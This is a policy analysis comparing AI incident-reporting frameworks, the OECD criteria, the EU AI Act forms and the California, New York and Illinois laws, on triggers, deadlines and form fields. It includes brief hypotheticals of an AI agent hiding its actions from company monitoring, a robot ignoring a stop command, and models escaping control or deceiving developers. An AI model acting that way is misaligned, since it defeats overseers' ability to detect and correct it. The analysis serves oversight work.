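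The OECD drew up a list of 88 candidate criteria from four resources. It kept the ten that appeared in at least three of them, including the country, the industry and the affected groups. It then added 19 by judgement, because it considered them essential for details the first ten didn't cover. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a short explanation of the framework, mentions relevance, frequency and feedback from policymakers and experts, but neither it nor the framework explains why each criterion was kept.

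Technical questions were the least likely to make the final list, which includes only three of the 15 candidates about the AI model and one of the ten about data, compared with nine of the 14 basic details about the incident. This is roughly what one would expect from the choice of resources. None of the four is a form for companies to report their own AI incidents to a regulator, and fields that recur in public databases are usually ones an outsider can fill in.

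### The full list

| Group | Criterion | Mandatory? | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 1. Title | Yes | Free text |
| | 2. Description | Yes | Free text |
| | 3. How the AI system is related to the incident | Yes | List and free text |
| | 4. Submitter's details and relation to the incident | Yes | List and free text |
| | 5. Date of first known occurrence | No | Date |
| | 6. Countries where it occurred | No | List |
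| | 7. Supporting material | Yes | Free text, links or uploaded files |
| | 8. Name and version of the system or product | No | Free text |
| | 9. Organisations that developed or deployed it | No | Free text |
| Harm details | 10. Severity | Yes | List, from hazard to disaster |
| | 11. Type of harm | Yes | List of seven types, such as physical, psychological or economic |
| | 12. Quantification of harm | No | List, such as deaths, injuries or economic losses |
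| | 13. Unintended or wrongful use | No | Checkbox and short text |
| People and planet | 14. Affected stakeholders | No | List, such as consumers, children or workers |
| | 15. Adverse impact on human or fundamental rights | No | Checkbox and short text |
| | 16. OECD AI principles concerned | No | List, such as fairness or privacy |
| Economic context | 17. Industry | No | List from an international standard |
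| | 18. Business function | No | List, such as human resources or logistics |
| | 19. Link to critical functions or infrastructure | No | Checkbox and list of sectors |
| | 20. Breadth of deployment | No | One choice, from pilot project to widespread |
| Data and input | 21. Link to the training data | No | Checkbox and short text |
| AI model | 22. Link to the AI model | No | Checkbox and short text |
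| | 23. Usage rights | No | List, such as fee-based or open source |
| | 24. Link to the interaction of several AI systems | No | Checkbox and short text |
| Task and output | 25. Task of the system | No | List, such as forecasting or content generation |
| | 26. Maximum level of autonomy | No | One choice of four levels |
| Other information | 27. Actions taken | No | List and free text |
| | 28. Steps to reproduce the incident | No | Free text |
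| | 29. Additional information | No | Free text |

Fifteen of the criteria have a list of answers, six have a checkbox, seven take free text and one takes a date. Most of the lists include "other" as an option. Officials can therefore count and compare most of the answers across reports without reading the descriptions, which is impossible with the four items in the state laws.

A report can meet all seven mandatory criteria without including the date, the country or the name of the system. The OECD wants anyone to be able to report, and someone refused a loan may not know which software made the decision. But without these details, an authority would struggle to tell whether two reports describe the same event. Supporting material is mandatory, which is easier for a journalist, who can attach an article, than for a victim, who may have only their own account.

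The severity criterion lets the submitter choose several answers, although one would normally expect a single level. An authority that wanted to count incidents by severity would have to limit submitters to one answer or decide which answer to use.

### Incident, serious incident and hazard

The severity options come from the OECD's definitions in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published nine months before the framework. An **AI incident** is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads directly or indirectly to harm. A **serious AI incident** is defined the same way, but with a higher threshold for each kind of harm.

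| Harm to | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| People | Injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Serious violation or serious breach |
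| Property, communities or the environment | Harm | Serious harm |

An **AI hazard** is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Near misses count as hazards. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or an AI disaster. An AI disaster disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources. A submitter could choose "serious hazard" for the earlier example, in which a terrorist group gets a model's help with a biological weapon but is arrested before using it.

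Perset and Aranda aligned the OECD's definition of a serious incident with the one in the EU AI Act, but the OECD's counts a rights violation only if it is serious. This is a better filter than the Commission's "large scale" condition because it doesn't exclude grave harm to one person. In a case the OECD describes, a faulty facial recognition match linked a man in Atlanta to a handbag theft in Louisiana. He spent ten days in jail and lost thousands of dollars. This is clearly an AI incident under the OECD definition, and probably a serious one.

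The OECD's basic definition is much wider than any of the legal triggers. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health. They place hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation under rights, and an organisation's financial losses under property. Harm can occur before anyone uses the system, for example if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on someone else's material. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one.

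The weak point is the word "serious", which Perset and Aranda describe as dependent on context and leave to each jurisdiction to define. The Netherlands could then classify the ten days in jail as a serious incident and Japan as an ordinary one, and both would be using the OECD's list correctly, so a total of serious incidents across countries would mean little. Perset and colleagues accept such differences and suggest that policymakers study them to learn how countries perceive incidents. That is a reasonable aim, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise of a global benchmark.

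### How the AI system was involved

The third criterion offers six possible links between a system and an incident, and the submitter can choose more than one. Perset and colleagues class three as direct:

- **Direct cause:** a self-driving car misreads a road sign and crashes.
- **Contributing factor:** a traffic management system adds to congestion during an emergency.
- **Failure to act:** a fraud detection system misses suspicious transactions.

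The other three are indirect: human error by a developer, operator or user; failure to comply with the law by a system that works as intended; and a category that combines overreliance with intentional misuse. Unfortunately, the two combined in the last category call for different responses. A doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggestion needs better training or a better interface, while a person who uses facial recognition to follow someone without consent needs to be stopped. Anyone counting the two separately would have to rely on the accompanying text or the checkbox for wrongful use.

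The categories also overlap with other criteria, so two people might record the same fault in different places. In one example, the OECD classifies a data scientist training a model on flawed data as human error, but the submitter could also tick the box for a link to the training data.

Even so, the OECD's approach to causes is more systematic than the European Commission's. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the Commission asks for relatively little about causes at first and leaves the definitive answer to the final report, whereas the OECD tries to capture causes in categories from the start. The Commission's approach suits a company that can investigate and report again. A journalist or a victim will probably submit just one report, so the OECD's approach may be the only option for them, but their choice of category will often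 be a guess.

### What the criteria add and what they omit

The OECD framework is strongest on the setting in which a system caused harm. It has separate criteria for the industry, the business function, the system's task and its level of autonomy, and none of the legal forms has a field for any of these. A labour ministry could, for example, filter reports by business function and level of autonomy to count the human resources incidents that involved software acting without a person's approval.

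Sidhu and colleagues observe that the Commission's form focuses narrowly on users, while the OECD's list of affected stakeholders includes children, businesses and trade unions. But the list has no options for ethnic minorities, disabled people or women, so someone reporting a recruitment tool that rejected female applicants would have to choose "other" or identify the group in the description.

Some criteria are less obviously useful to a regulator. The OECD's AI principles, such as accountability and fairness, are so broad that several could apply to almost any incident, and different submitters will choose different ones. The steps to reproduce an incident could help engineers find a fault, but they could also be dangerous. For example, if a report included the exact prompt that disables a model's safeguards, an authority that published the report would also spread the prompt.

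The omissions follow largely from the decision to accept reports from anyone. The framework has no field for the date on which a company became aware of the incident, because a journalist wouldn't know it. It also has no fields for the end date, the stage of the report, other authorities already informed or evidence the company has preserved. An optional criterion lets a company's staff describe what they did in response, but it has no place for a root cause analysis. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that countries may need additional guidelines to obtain information about causes and mitigations from people with privileged access.

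That information is valuable because the company may be the only one that has it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly contain high-level information, which is enough to identify trends, while developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. A country that used only the OECD's criteria could learn that chatbots harm more children than before, but not which safeguard had failed.

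Like the EU's high-risk form, the framework has no separate field for the name of the underlying model, although a submitter could give it when explaining a link to the AI model. One free-text field covers both the organisations that developed the system and those that deployed it, so a report may not make clear which organisations did which.

### Adoption so far

No government appears to have adopted the 29 criteria as its reporting form. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that by May 2026 only the EU, California and New York had passed laws on AI incident reporting, and that no other jurisdiction encouraged voluntary reports. Illinois followed in July. None of the four uses the OECD's list, though the European Commission has said it aims to align its guidance with the OECD framework.

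The OECD's definitions have had more influence than its criteria. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, built its proposal for mandatory reporting on the OECD's definition of an incident. Under that proposal, reports would include more technical documentation than the OECD asks for and more detail about the harm, such as whether it can be remedied.

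The OECD does not seem to have revised the criteria since 2025. The Hiroshima reporting framework, a separate scheme with a similar name, has changed, which may cause confusion. AI developers use that framework to describe voluntarily how they manage risks, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* analyses submissions to version 2.0.

### How far the OECD's own monitor fills them in

The closest thing to a working example is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. Its entries come from news articles, not from reports submitted to the OECD. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software groups articles about the same event, and language models classify the event as an incident, a hazard or neither. Another model then uses up to three of the articles to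 fill in the title, summary, type of harm, severity, country and other details.

In September 2026, visitors to the monitor could filter its entries by eight of the criteria: country, industry, AI principle, type of harm, affected stakeholders, business function, task and autonomy. Including the title, description, date, severity and linked articles, the monitor displayed 13 of the 29 criteria. It may hold more information than it displays, but news articles rarely contain much about training data, usage rights or system versions.

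Even where the monitor fills in a criterion, it sometimes departs from the framework's list of answers. It uses its own industry list instead of the international standard, separates deaths from injuries, and includes women among the affected stakeholders. The last two changes are improvements, but Perset and colleagues wanted the monitor to align closely with the framework. A country that followed the published lists would need to convert its industry codes before comparing its data with the OECD's.

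*AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a method for ranking AI harms, criticises the monitor for using language models instead of experts to identify the affected groups. That may not be the monitor's main problem, because in a test by Mengesha and colleagues, a language model matching incidents to a precise description agreed with several people about as well as they agreed with one another. The test was small and used a different model from the OECD's, but it suggests that expert labels would not be perfectly consistent either.

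The monitor's reliance on news coverage is a bigger limitation. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or widely spread harm. A credit scoring system that penalises certain neighbourhoods, for example, may never make the news. The monitor also gathers articles on an event for only four days, and later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. It could easily count the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face more than once, because new details were still emerging at a hearing in August.

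The monitor also has no explicit fields for how an AI agent's failure came about, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a database for such failures. The level of autonomy shows whether a person was supervising the agent, but not which tools it could use or what permissions it had. The 29 criteria have no field for those details either, which would matter in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion.

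The OECD planned to test the framework by letting people submit incidents directly to the monitor using the 29 criteria. It was still developing the submission process in September 2025, and a year later it still described the monitor as an automated media monitor in beta. Until the monitor accepts submissions, it can show how well a language model fills in some of the criteria from news articles, but not whether companies or victims would understand the questions and answer them in the same way.

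## Which events must be reported, and by when

Under the OECD framework, anyone may report an AI hazard or incident at any time. The laws require reports of far fewer events and differ on which ones. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and in the Illinois law match California's almost word for word, so the three states share a column in the table below.

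Each row covers one event by itself, so if a blackout kills somebody, the row for death also applies. "Catastrophe" is short for what the state laws call a catastrophic risk that has materialised. This means a single incident that involves one of the listed kinds of conduct and causes either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

| Event | EU, high-risk systems (draft form; duty not yet applicable in practice) | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | California (in force), New York and Illinois (from 1 January 2027) | OECD category (voluntary) |
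|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Reportable | Reportable | On a condition: weight theft or loss of control caused it, or it was part of a catastrophe | Serious incident |
| Serious physical injury | Reportable | Reportable | On the same condition as death | Serious incident |
| Psychological harm | On a condition: it keeps the person from significant everyday activities | On a condition: it is serious | On a condition: it was part of a catastrophe, and "serious injury" includes it | Incident, or serious incident if grave |
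| Infrastructure disruption | On a condition: serious and irreversible | On a condition: serious and irreversible | On a condition: catastrophe | Incident, or serious incident if also irreversible |
| Rights infringement | On a condition: large scale, according to the draft guidance | Reportable | Not reportable | Incident, or serious incident if grave |
| Property damage | On a condition: serious | On a condition: serious | On a condition: catastrophe | Incident, or serious incident if grave |
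| Environmental damage | On a condition: serious | On a condition: serious | On a condition: catastrophe, counted as property damage | Incident, or serious incident if grave |
| Theft of model weights | Not reportable | Reportable, though a company that hasn't signed the Code could dispute it | On a condition: death or bodily injury results | Probably a hazard |
| Loss of control | Not reportable | On a condition: the model gains access to its own weights or causes another serious cybersecurity breach | On a condition: it causes death or bodily injury | Hazard |
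| Deception of the developer | Not reportable | Not reportable | On a condition: outside a test for it, and showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Hazard |
| No harm yet | Not reportable | On a condition: serious cybersecurity breach | On a condition: deception of the kind just described | Hazard, if harm is plausible |

Makers of medical AI and some other systems already have to report incidents under other EU laws, so they will use the high-risk form only for infringements of rights.

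None of the laws is the strictest for every event. The EU rules cover far more kinds of harm, but an incident in which a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone may be reportable only in the three states. A company therefore has to check each incident against every law that applies.

### How much harm

The EU requires a report for even one death, whereas the California and New York laws cover most deaths only if a single incident has more than 50 victims. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice about a heart medicine and 60 people die over a year, in separate cases. The model's provider would have to report all of the deaths to the AI Office. It probably wouldn't have to report any in California, because the deaths didn't result from a single incident and bad medical advice isn't on the law's list of conduct.

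For small injuries, however, the state rules can be broader than the EU's. If a robot controlled by a frontier model ignores a command to stop and badly bruises a technician, California and New York may require a report. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, most bruises would not be serious enough to report.

The thresholds for property damage differ most. If an AI system starts a fire that destroys a €300 million warehouse and nobody is hurt, the damage is clearly serious under EU law but far below the $1 billion threshold in California and New York.

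The two EU columns differ on when a rights violation must be reported, because the Commission's "large scale" condition applies only to high-risk systems. On a literal reading, the developer of a recruitment tool's underlying model would have to report a single unlawful rejection, but the toolmaker would not. That is backwards, since the toolmaker is much more likely to know about the rejection. The AI Office will probably not insist on the literal reading, but it has not published its own threshold.

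### The causal link

EU law covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly". If a gang uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies while the ambulance drives on to the next city, the harm is clearly indirect. The Commission's test for high-risk systems would be met if the patient would probably have lived without the incident.

The state laws use narrower wording. They cover a theft of model weights that "results in" death or bodily injury and a loss of control "causing" death or bodily injury, but neither phrase mentions indirect harm. If a gang used stolen weights in an attack and a patient died, the developer could argue that the gang's decision to attack caused the death and that the theft only made the attack possible.

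I don't think this argument would work for stolen weights, because a copied file hurts nobody until someone uses it.

If a thief's later crime always broke the causal chain, that part of the definition would almost never apply. The argument is stronger for loss of control. A model that has escaped control can injure people without anyone's help, so a court could limit "causing" to such cases. The definition of catastrophic risk is even looser, because the developer's work with the model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm.

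Unlike the draft guidance, the Code and the state laws also don't exclude harm from unforeseeable misuse. That makes sense for models, because theft and deliberate misuse are among the main dangers.

The laws also differ in how sure a company must be about the cause. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a provider to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. New York and Illinois require facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The definition of such an incident usually includes an injury and its cause, so the developer needs a reasonable belief about both. California's law refers only to discovering the incident. None of the texts gives a percentage, but if investigators think it 60% likely that attackers used a stolen model, the developer should report to the AI Office, New York and Illinois.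 It could argue that it hasn't yet discovered anything it must report to California. At 30%, the Code might still require a report, while New York's law probably would not.

### Whether harm must already have happened

Most of the triggers depend on harm that has already occurred. The main exceptions are cybersecurity breaches under the Code and deception under the state laws. Infringements of rights are a partial exception, because under EU law the infringement itself is enough. If a recruitment tool unlawfully rejects women, its provider must report this even if the women suffer no further harm.

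California seems to have deliberately limited reporting of model weight theft to cases that cause injury, because the wider whistleblower definition in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* comes from the same Act. Even that definition would not cover a theft that has had no consequences yet.

Other EU laws show that authorities can handle reports about potential harm. According to the European Commission's draft guidance, operators of critical services must report incidents that could significantly disrupt those services, and the NIS2 cybersecurity rules cover incidents capable of causing severe operational disruption. Suppose an engineer stops an AI system just before it opens the wrong valves at a waterworks. The waterworks might have to report this within 24 hours, but the maker of the AI system would have no duty to do so under the AI Act.

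The usual objection is that authorities would receive too many reports, since software often makes harmless mistakes. The infrastructure rules address this by requiring reports only when the possible disruption is significant. AI laws could do the same, for example by covering every theft of a frontier model's weights, which should be rare. It would be harder to decide which cases of deception or lost control are dangerous enough to report.

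### When the time starts

| Regime | The time starts when the company |
|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | becomes aware of the serious incident |
| EU, general-purpose models (Code) | becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident |
| California | discovers the critical safety incident |
| New York | determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that one has |
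| Illinois | learns enough for a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| 24-hour duty in all three states | discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |

The OECD framework has no deadline.

Because of these differences, the same fact can start the countdown to one deadline but not another. In the next table, a developer that has signed the Code learns in five steps about a theft and a fatal attack.

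| What the developer learns | EU, under the Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has copied its model's weights | 5 days start for the theft | Nothing starts | Nothing starts |
| Somewhere, attackers used an unknown AI model and a patient died | Nothing starts | Nothing starts | Nothing starts |
| Traces left by the attackers show that they probably used the stolen copy | 5 days start for the attack and 10 for the death | 15 days arguably start | 72 hours start |
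| Investigators confirm it | Already running | 15 days start, if they haven't already | Already running |
| Lawyers conclude that this is a critical safety incident | Already running | Already running | New York's alternative starting point; Illinois already running |

The second step could delay a report by months, because no deadline starts until someone connects the death to the model. The Code includes a commitment to look for incidents in media reports and other sources, but the state provisions on incident reports have no equivalent.

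The laws also don't specify whose knowledge counts. If an engineer sees signs of an incident on Monday and tells the legal department on Thursday, New York's 72 hours may already have expired. A company can avoid this by instructing its security staff to pass on any suspected incident the same day and record the time.

For high-risk systems, the deadline may also depend on when the customer learns of the incident, because Article 73 counts the days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. This probably means a deployer that has taken over the provider's duty to report because it can't reach the provider. If it meant any deployer, a provider could miss a deadline before hearing of the incident. The number of days is a maximum, and the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. A provider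 that is sure of the cause on the second day shouldn't wait until the fifteenth. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, these rules also apply to the systems whose providers will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

### A calendar for January 2027

On Monday 4 January 2027, at 09:00 in San Francisco, a developer learns that criminals stole its model's weights and used them in a cyberattack that killed someone. It had not known about the theft. The developer has signed the Code, offers the model in the EU and is a frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws took effect three days earlier.

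| Recipient and reason | Time allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Police or another suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | 24 hours | Tuesday 5 January, 09:00 |
| AI Office, if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | 2 days | Wednesday 6 January, midnight |
| New York's DIGIT | 72 hours | Thursday 7 January, 09:00 |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Thursday 7 January, 09:00 |
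| AI Office, for the cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Saturday 9 January, or possibly Monday 11 January |
| AI Office, for the death | 10 days | Thursday 14 January |
| California's Cal OES | 15 days | Tuesday 19 January |

The high-risk form plays no part, because no system counts as high-risk under the Act until December 2027.

**The 24-hour duty** depends on whether the incident still poses an imminent danger. The criminals have killed once and still have the weights, so a careful developer would assume that it does. In each state, the disclosure must go to "an authority" appropriate to the incident. One call to the FBI, which has nationwide jurisdiction, would probably satisfy all three laws.

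**Counting days in the EU.** *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (Council of the European Communities, 1971) sets the rules. The day of the event doesn't count, so if the event happens on Monday 4 January, the first day is Tuesday 5 January and the fifth is Saturday 9 January. A period in days that ends on a weekend or public holiday continues to the end of the next working day, so a five-day period would end on Monday 11 January. A ten-day period would end on Thursday 14 January and need no adjustment.

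The Code's five-day limit may not get this extension. The regulation applies to acts of the Council or the Commission. The AI Act, which the Council adopted together with the Parliament, probably counts, but the five-day limit appears only in the Code, which independent experts wrote. The AI Office might well accept a report on Monday, but a company gains little by testing this and should treat Saturday as the deadline.

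Under the same regulation, any period of two days or more must include at least two working days, so the EU's two-day limit can last longer than New York's 72 hours. If the developer had learned of the attack on Friday 8 January, a two-day limit covered by the regulation would have run until the end of Tuesday 12 January, while New York's 72 hours would have expired on Monday morning.

**Hours and time zones.** The EU's weekend extension doesn't apply to periods measured in hours. The EU rules don't count the hour in which the event happens, so 24 hours from 09:00 would end at 10:00 the next day. That extra hour may not apply in the United States. If the 72-hour period ends at 09:00 in San Francisco, it is then noon in New York and 11:00 in Illinois. EU deadlines presumably end at midnight in Brussels, which is 15:00 in San Francisco.

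In California, the deadline is Tuesday 19 January if the day of discovery is left out of the count, or Monday 18 January, the Martin Luther King Jr. Day public holiday, if it is included.

**Events before 1 January.** The attack may have taken place in December, before the New York and Illinois laws took effect. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) counts the time from when the developer determines or learns that an incident occurred, and it doesn't exclude earlier incidents. A developer could argue that the law doesn't apply to them, but missing the deadline would be worse for the developer than filing a short report.

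### One schedule for every regime

The safest starting point is the earliest one, which is usually the moment when the developer has good reason to suspect that its model was involved. If it counts everything from then, it doesn't have to decide whether it has "discovered" or "determined" anything. In the January case, the following schedule meets every deadline:

1. **By Tuesday 5 January, 09:00:** call the FBI or another suitable authority, and keep a record of the call.
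2. **By Wednesday 6 January, 15:00 in San Francisco:** send the AI Office an initial report that covers the theft, the attack and the death. This meets the limits of two, five and ten days together.
3. **By Thursday 7 January, 09:00:** report to DIGIT, to both Illinois offices and to Cal OES.
4. **By Wednesday 3 February:** if the incident is still unresolved, send the AI Office an intermediate report, then another at least every four weeks.
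5. **Within 60 days after resolving the incident:** send the AI Office the final report.

If the attack clearly did no lasting damage to infrastructure, the second step can wait until Thursday, and all the written reports can go out together.

The main drawback of this schedule is that the developer reports to California 12 days before it has to, when it knows less. Some lawyers will therefore want to use the full 15 days, but DIGIT may share the New York report with Cal OES before then. A sensible compromise is to send all three states the same short account on Thursday, with uncertain points marked, and send California an amended report by 19 January.

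If the developer had discovered the theft in December, it would have had to send the AI Office a separate report then. The deadlines counted from 4 January would not change, because the attack and the death are new events.

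## The forms compared field by field

After an incident, a developer has to answer different questions for each authority. The crosswalk below compares the five forms on 30 data elements. Only two elements have a field on every form, and the information requested for both varies somewhat between forms.

### How to read the crosswalk

Each row starts with a definition of the element. The marks show how each form compares with that definition.

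| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | The form has a field that asks for this | Both EU forms ask for the start and end dates of the incident |
| Wider | A field asks for this together with something else, so somebody has to separate the two | The general-purpose form asks for the harm and the victims in one item |
| Narrower | A field asks for only part of this | California asks for one date, not a start and an end |
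| Text | No field names this, but it belongs in a description that the form asks for | On the high-risk form, a provider can mention the underlying model when it explains what went wrong |
| Absent | A company could answer every question fully without giving this | The high-risk form doesn't ask what the authority should do |

Four rules settle the doubtful cases, so that a reader can repeat the count:

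1. A field counts if its wording names the element or an obvious equivalent. It doesn't matter whether the field is optional or belongs only in a later report.
2. A description of an incident covers what happened, where, to whom and with which system. It covers causes only if the form asks about causes. It doesn't cover the company's response or facts about the report itself.
3. Boxes for general comments don't count, because they could hold anything.
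4. A field that is wider in one way and narrower in another gets the mark "narrower", because missing information is the bigger problem.

The first column follows the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*. The second follows the nine items in the Code of Practice, as Zacherl reproduces them, and omits any administrative boxes that the Commission's template adds, such as one for the provider's name. The California and New York columns follow the four items in each statute, but the states' portals may add questions. An Illinois column would have the same marks as New York's, except that Illinois law leaves internal use out of the developer's own duty.

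| Data element | EU, high-risk (draft) | EU, general-purpose (in force) | California (in force) | New York (from 1 January 2027) | OECD (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporter: who is reporting and how to reach them | Same | Absent | Absent | Absent | Same |
| 2. Other authorities told | Same | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 3. Report stage: initial, later or final | Same | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
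| 4. Why the event is reportable | Narrower | Absent | Same | Same | Absent |
| 5. Dates of occurrence: start and end | Same | Same | Narrower | Narrower | Narrower |
| 6. Date of detection | Same | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 7. Date the company knew the event was reportable | Same | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 8. Place: every country where it occurred | Narrower | Text | Text | Text | Same |
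| 9. Product or system: name and version | Same | Text | Text | Text | Same |
| 10. Underlying AI model: name and version | Text | Same | Text | Text | Text |
| 11. Organisations that developed and used the system | Narrower | Text | Text | Text | Same |
| 12. Purpose or task of the system | Wider | Text | Text | Text | Same |
| 13. Sector | Text | Text | Text | Text | Same |
| 14. Level of autonomy | Text | Text | Text | Text | Same |
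| 15. Internal use by the developer | Text | Text | Same | Same | Text |
| 16. Type of harm | Same | Wider | Text | Text | Same |
| 17. Severity of harm | Text | Text | Text | Text | Same |
| 18. Groups of people affected | Text | Wider | Text | Text | Same |
| 19. Number of people harmed | Narrower | Text | Text | Text | Wider |
| 20. Chain of events | Wider | Same | Narrower | Narrower | Wider |
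| 21. Root cause | Same | Same | Absent | Absent | Narrower |
| 22. Failed safeguards | Text | Wider | Absent | Absent | Text |
| 23. Inputs or steps that produced the failure | Text | Wider | Absent | Absent | Same |
| 24. Misuse of the system | Text | Text | Text | Text | Same |
| 25. Evidence | Absent | Narrower | Absent | Absent | Same |
| 26. Related near misses | Absent | Narrower | Absent | Absent | Absent |
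| 27. Action already taken | Same | Wider | Absent | Absent | Same |
| 28. Action planned | Narrower | Wider | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 29. Recommendations to the authority | Absent | Same | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 30. Review of the risk assessment | Same | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The high-risk form is marked "narrower" for place because the name of the receiving authority reveals one country at most. It is also marked "narrower" for organisations because it names the deployer only if the deployer submits the report. The OECD form is marked "absent" for near misses because it has no question about earlier ones, although anyone can report a near miss as a separate event by choosing "hazard" as the severity.

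### The counts

An instrument asks for an element if its mark is "same", "wider" or "narrower".

| | EU, high-risk | EU, general-purpose | California | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 11 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Wider | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Narrower | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Elements asked for** | **18** | **13** | **4** | **4** | **18** |
| Text | 9 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Absent | 3 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 9 |

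The dates of occurrence and the chain of events are the only elements common to all five instruments. The reporter could count as a third, since every authority presumably records who sent a report. The three instruments that are not state laws share five elements: the same two, plus the type of harm, the root cause and the action already taken.

These totals depend on which rows the table includes. It leaves out several items that only the OECD asks for, such as the AI principles concerned and the system's usage rights, as well as the lot and serial numbers on the high-risk form. Including them would raise the totals for those two forms but barely change the number of shared elements, because California and New York ask for only four things.

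The EU's two forms share only six elements, while the high-risk form shares 11 with the OECD's list. The European Commission aimed to align its work on high-risk systems with the OECD wherever possible, and it has partly succeeded in its choice of questions. But only four of those 11 elements are marked "same" on both forms: the reporter, the name and version of the system, the type of harm and the action already taken. The general-purpose form comes from a code that independent experts wrote, and nobody seems to have reconciled it with the Commission's own draft.

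A form's length is a poor guide to how much it covers. The high-risk form has about 80 entries and covers 18 of the elements, while the general-purpose form covers 13 with nine items. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 12 forms for reporting AI flaws to developers, security bodies and incident databases. The longest, from the security organisation MITRE, had 53 fields and covered 19 kinds of information, while the OECD's had 29 fields and covered 21.

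### Several dates or one

The high-risk form has six dates: when the company submitted the report, when the incident started and ended, when somebody detected it, when the company knew it was reportable, and when the next report is due. The general-purpose form has the incident's start and end dates. California and New York each have one date, "the date of the critical safety incident", and the OECD has the date of the first known occurrence.

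Suppose an AI agent at a developer starts hiding its actions from the company's monitoring on 2 February 2027. An engineer notices on 9 March, and the company shuts the agent down the next day. The deception meets the state laws' definition, so the developer must report it in New York. The developer could reasonably enter either 2 February or 10 March as the date of the incident, and another developer with an identical incident might choose differently. Neither date shows that the deception went unnoticed for five weeks, which may matter most to an authority concerned with oversight. The high-risk form would show this, but no company would report this incident on that form.

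The missing dates also make the deadlines hard to enforce. Four of the instruments set a deadline that starts when the company learns of the incident, but only the high-risk form has a field for when the company learned of it.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that even the Commission's form, one of the fuller ones, doesn't define the end date, which could be the day the company fixed the system, the day the harm stopped or the day somebody remedied it. In a power cut, these may fall within a few hours of each other. But if a credit scoring tool wrongly rejects borrowers, the provider may repair it in June while the banks go on reviewing the rejected applications until September. The template Sidhu and colleagues propose uses the day the system returned to normal functioning. That is the easiest date for a company to establish, but it doesn't show how long people suffered the effects.

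Uncertain dates are a simpler problem. The high-risk form takes dates as a year, month and day, so a provider that knows only that a fault began "in the spring" has to guess a day or leave the field empty. The Code of Practice accepts approximate dates, but an official reading "1 April" can't tell whether the date is approximate unless the provider says so. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the reporter mark every date as known, estimated or unknown. This would take a few seconds and would keep guesses from being counted as known dates in statistics.

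### Users affected and people harmed

The mark "narrower" in row 19 overstates what the high-risk form covers. The form asks only about "users", which in the Commission's guidance means the organisations that operate a system, so the answer may not include any of the victims.

For a chatbot, the user and the victim are usually the same person, so a count of users would work fairly well. But a company would report most chatbot incidents on the form for general-purpose models, which has a field for "the victim or affected group" and none for the number of people affected. A provider could answer "teenagers in France" without saying how many.

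The OECD comes closest, with a criterion called quantification of harm. Its options include deaths, injuries, economic losses and the number of affected stakeholders. In the detailed list by Perset and colleagues, however, the submitter only selects options and has no place to enter a figure. Somebody could tick "death" after an accident that killed one person or 200. A country that adopted this criterion would need to add a box for the number and decide whether a business that lost money counts as one stakeholder, as an injured person does.

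Sidhu and colleagues propose separate counts for users and non-users, each marked as known, estimated or unknown. They also suggest that these numbers could be optional in the first report or left for a later one, because a company may not have them yet. This is sensible after a death, which is reportable whatever the total. It works less well for discrimination, because under the Commission's draft guidance a provider needs some idea of the scale to know whether it has to report.

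A count of the people affected would also help show the amount of harm, because the number of reports shows very little about it. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm that one model causes in many places is one incident or many. Suppose a faulty update makes a medical chatbot recommend the wrong dose to 30 patients in 12 countries. The developer might file one report or 30, and the Code allows it to combine similar incidents. The number of patients would be 30 either way, but the form has no field for it.

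### Three meanings of "model"

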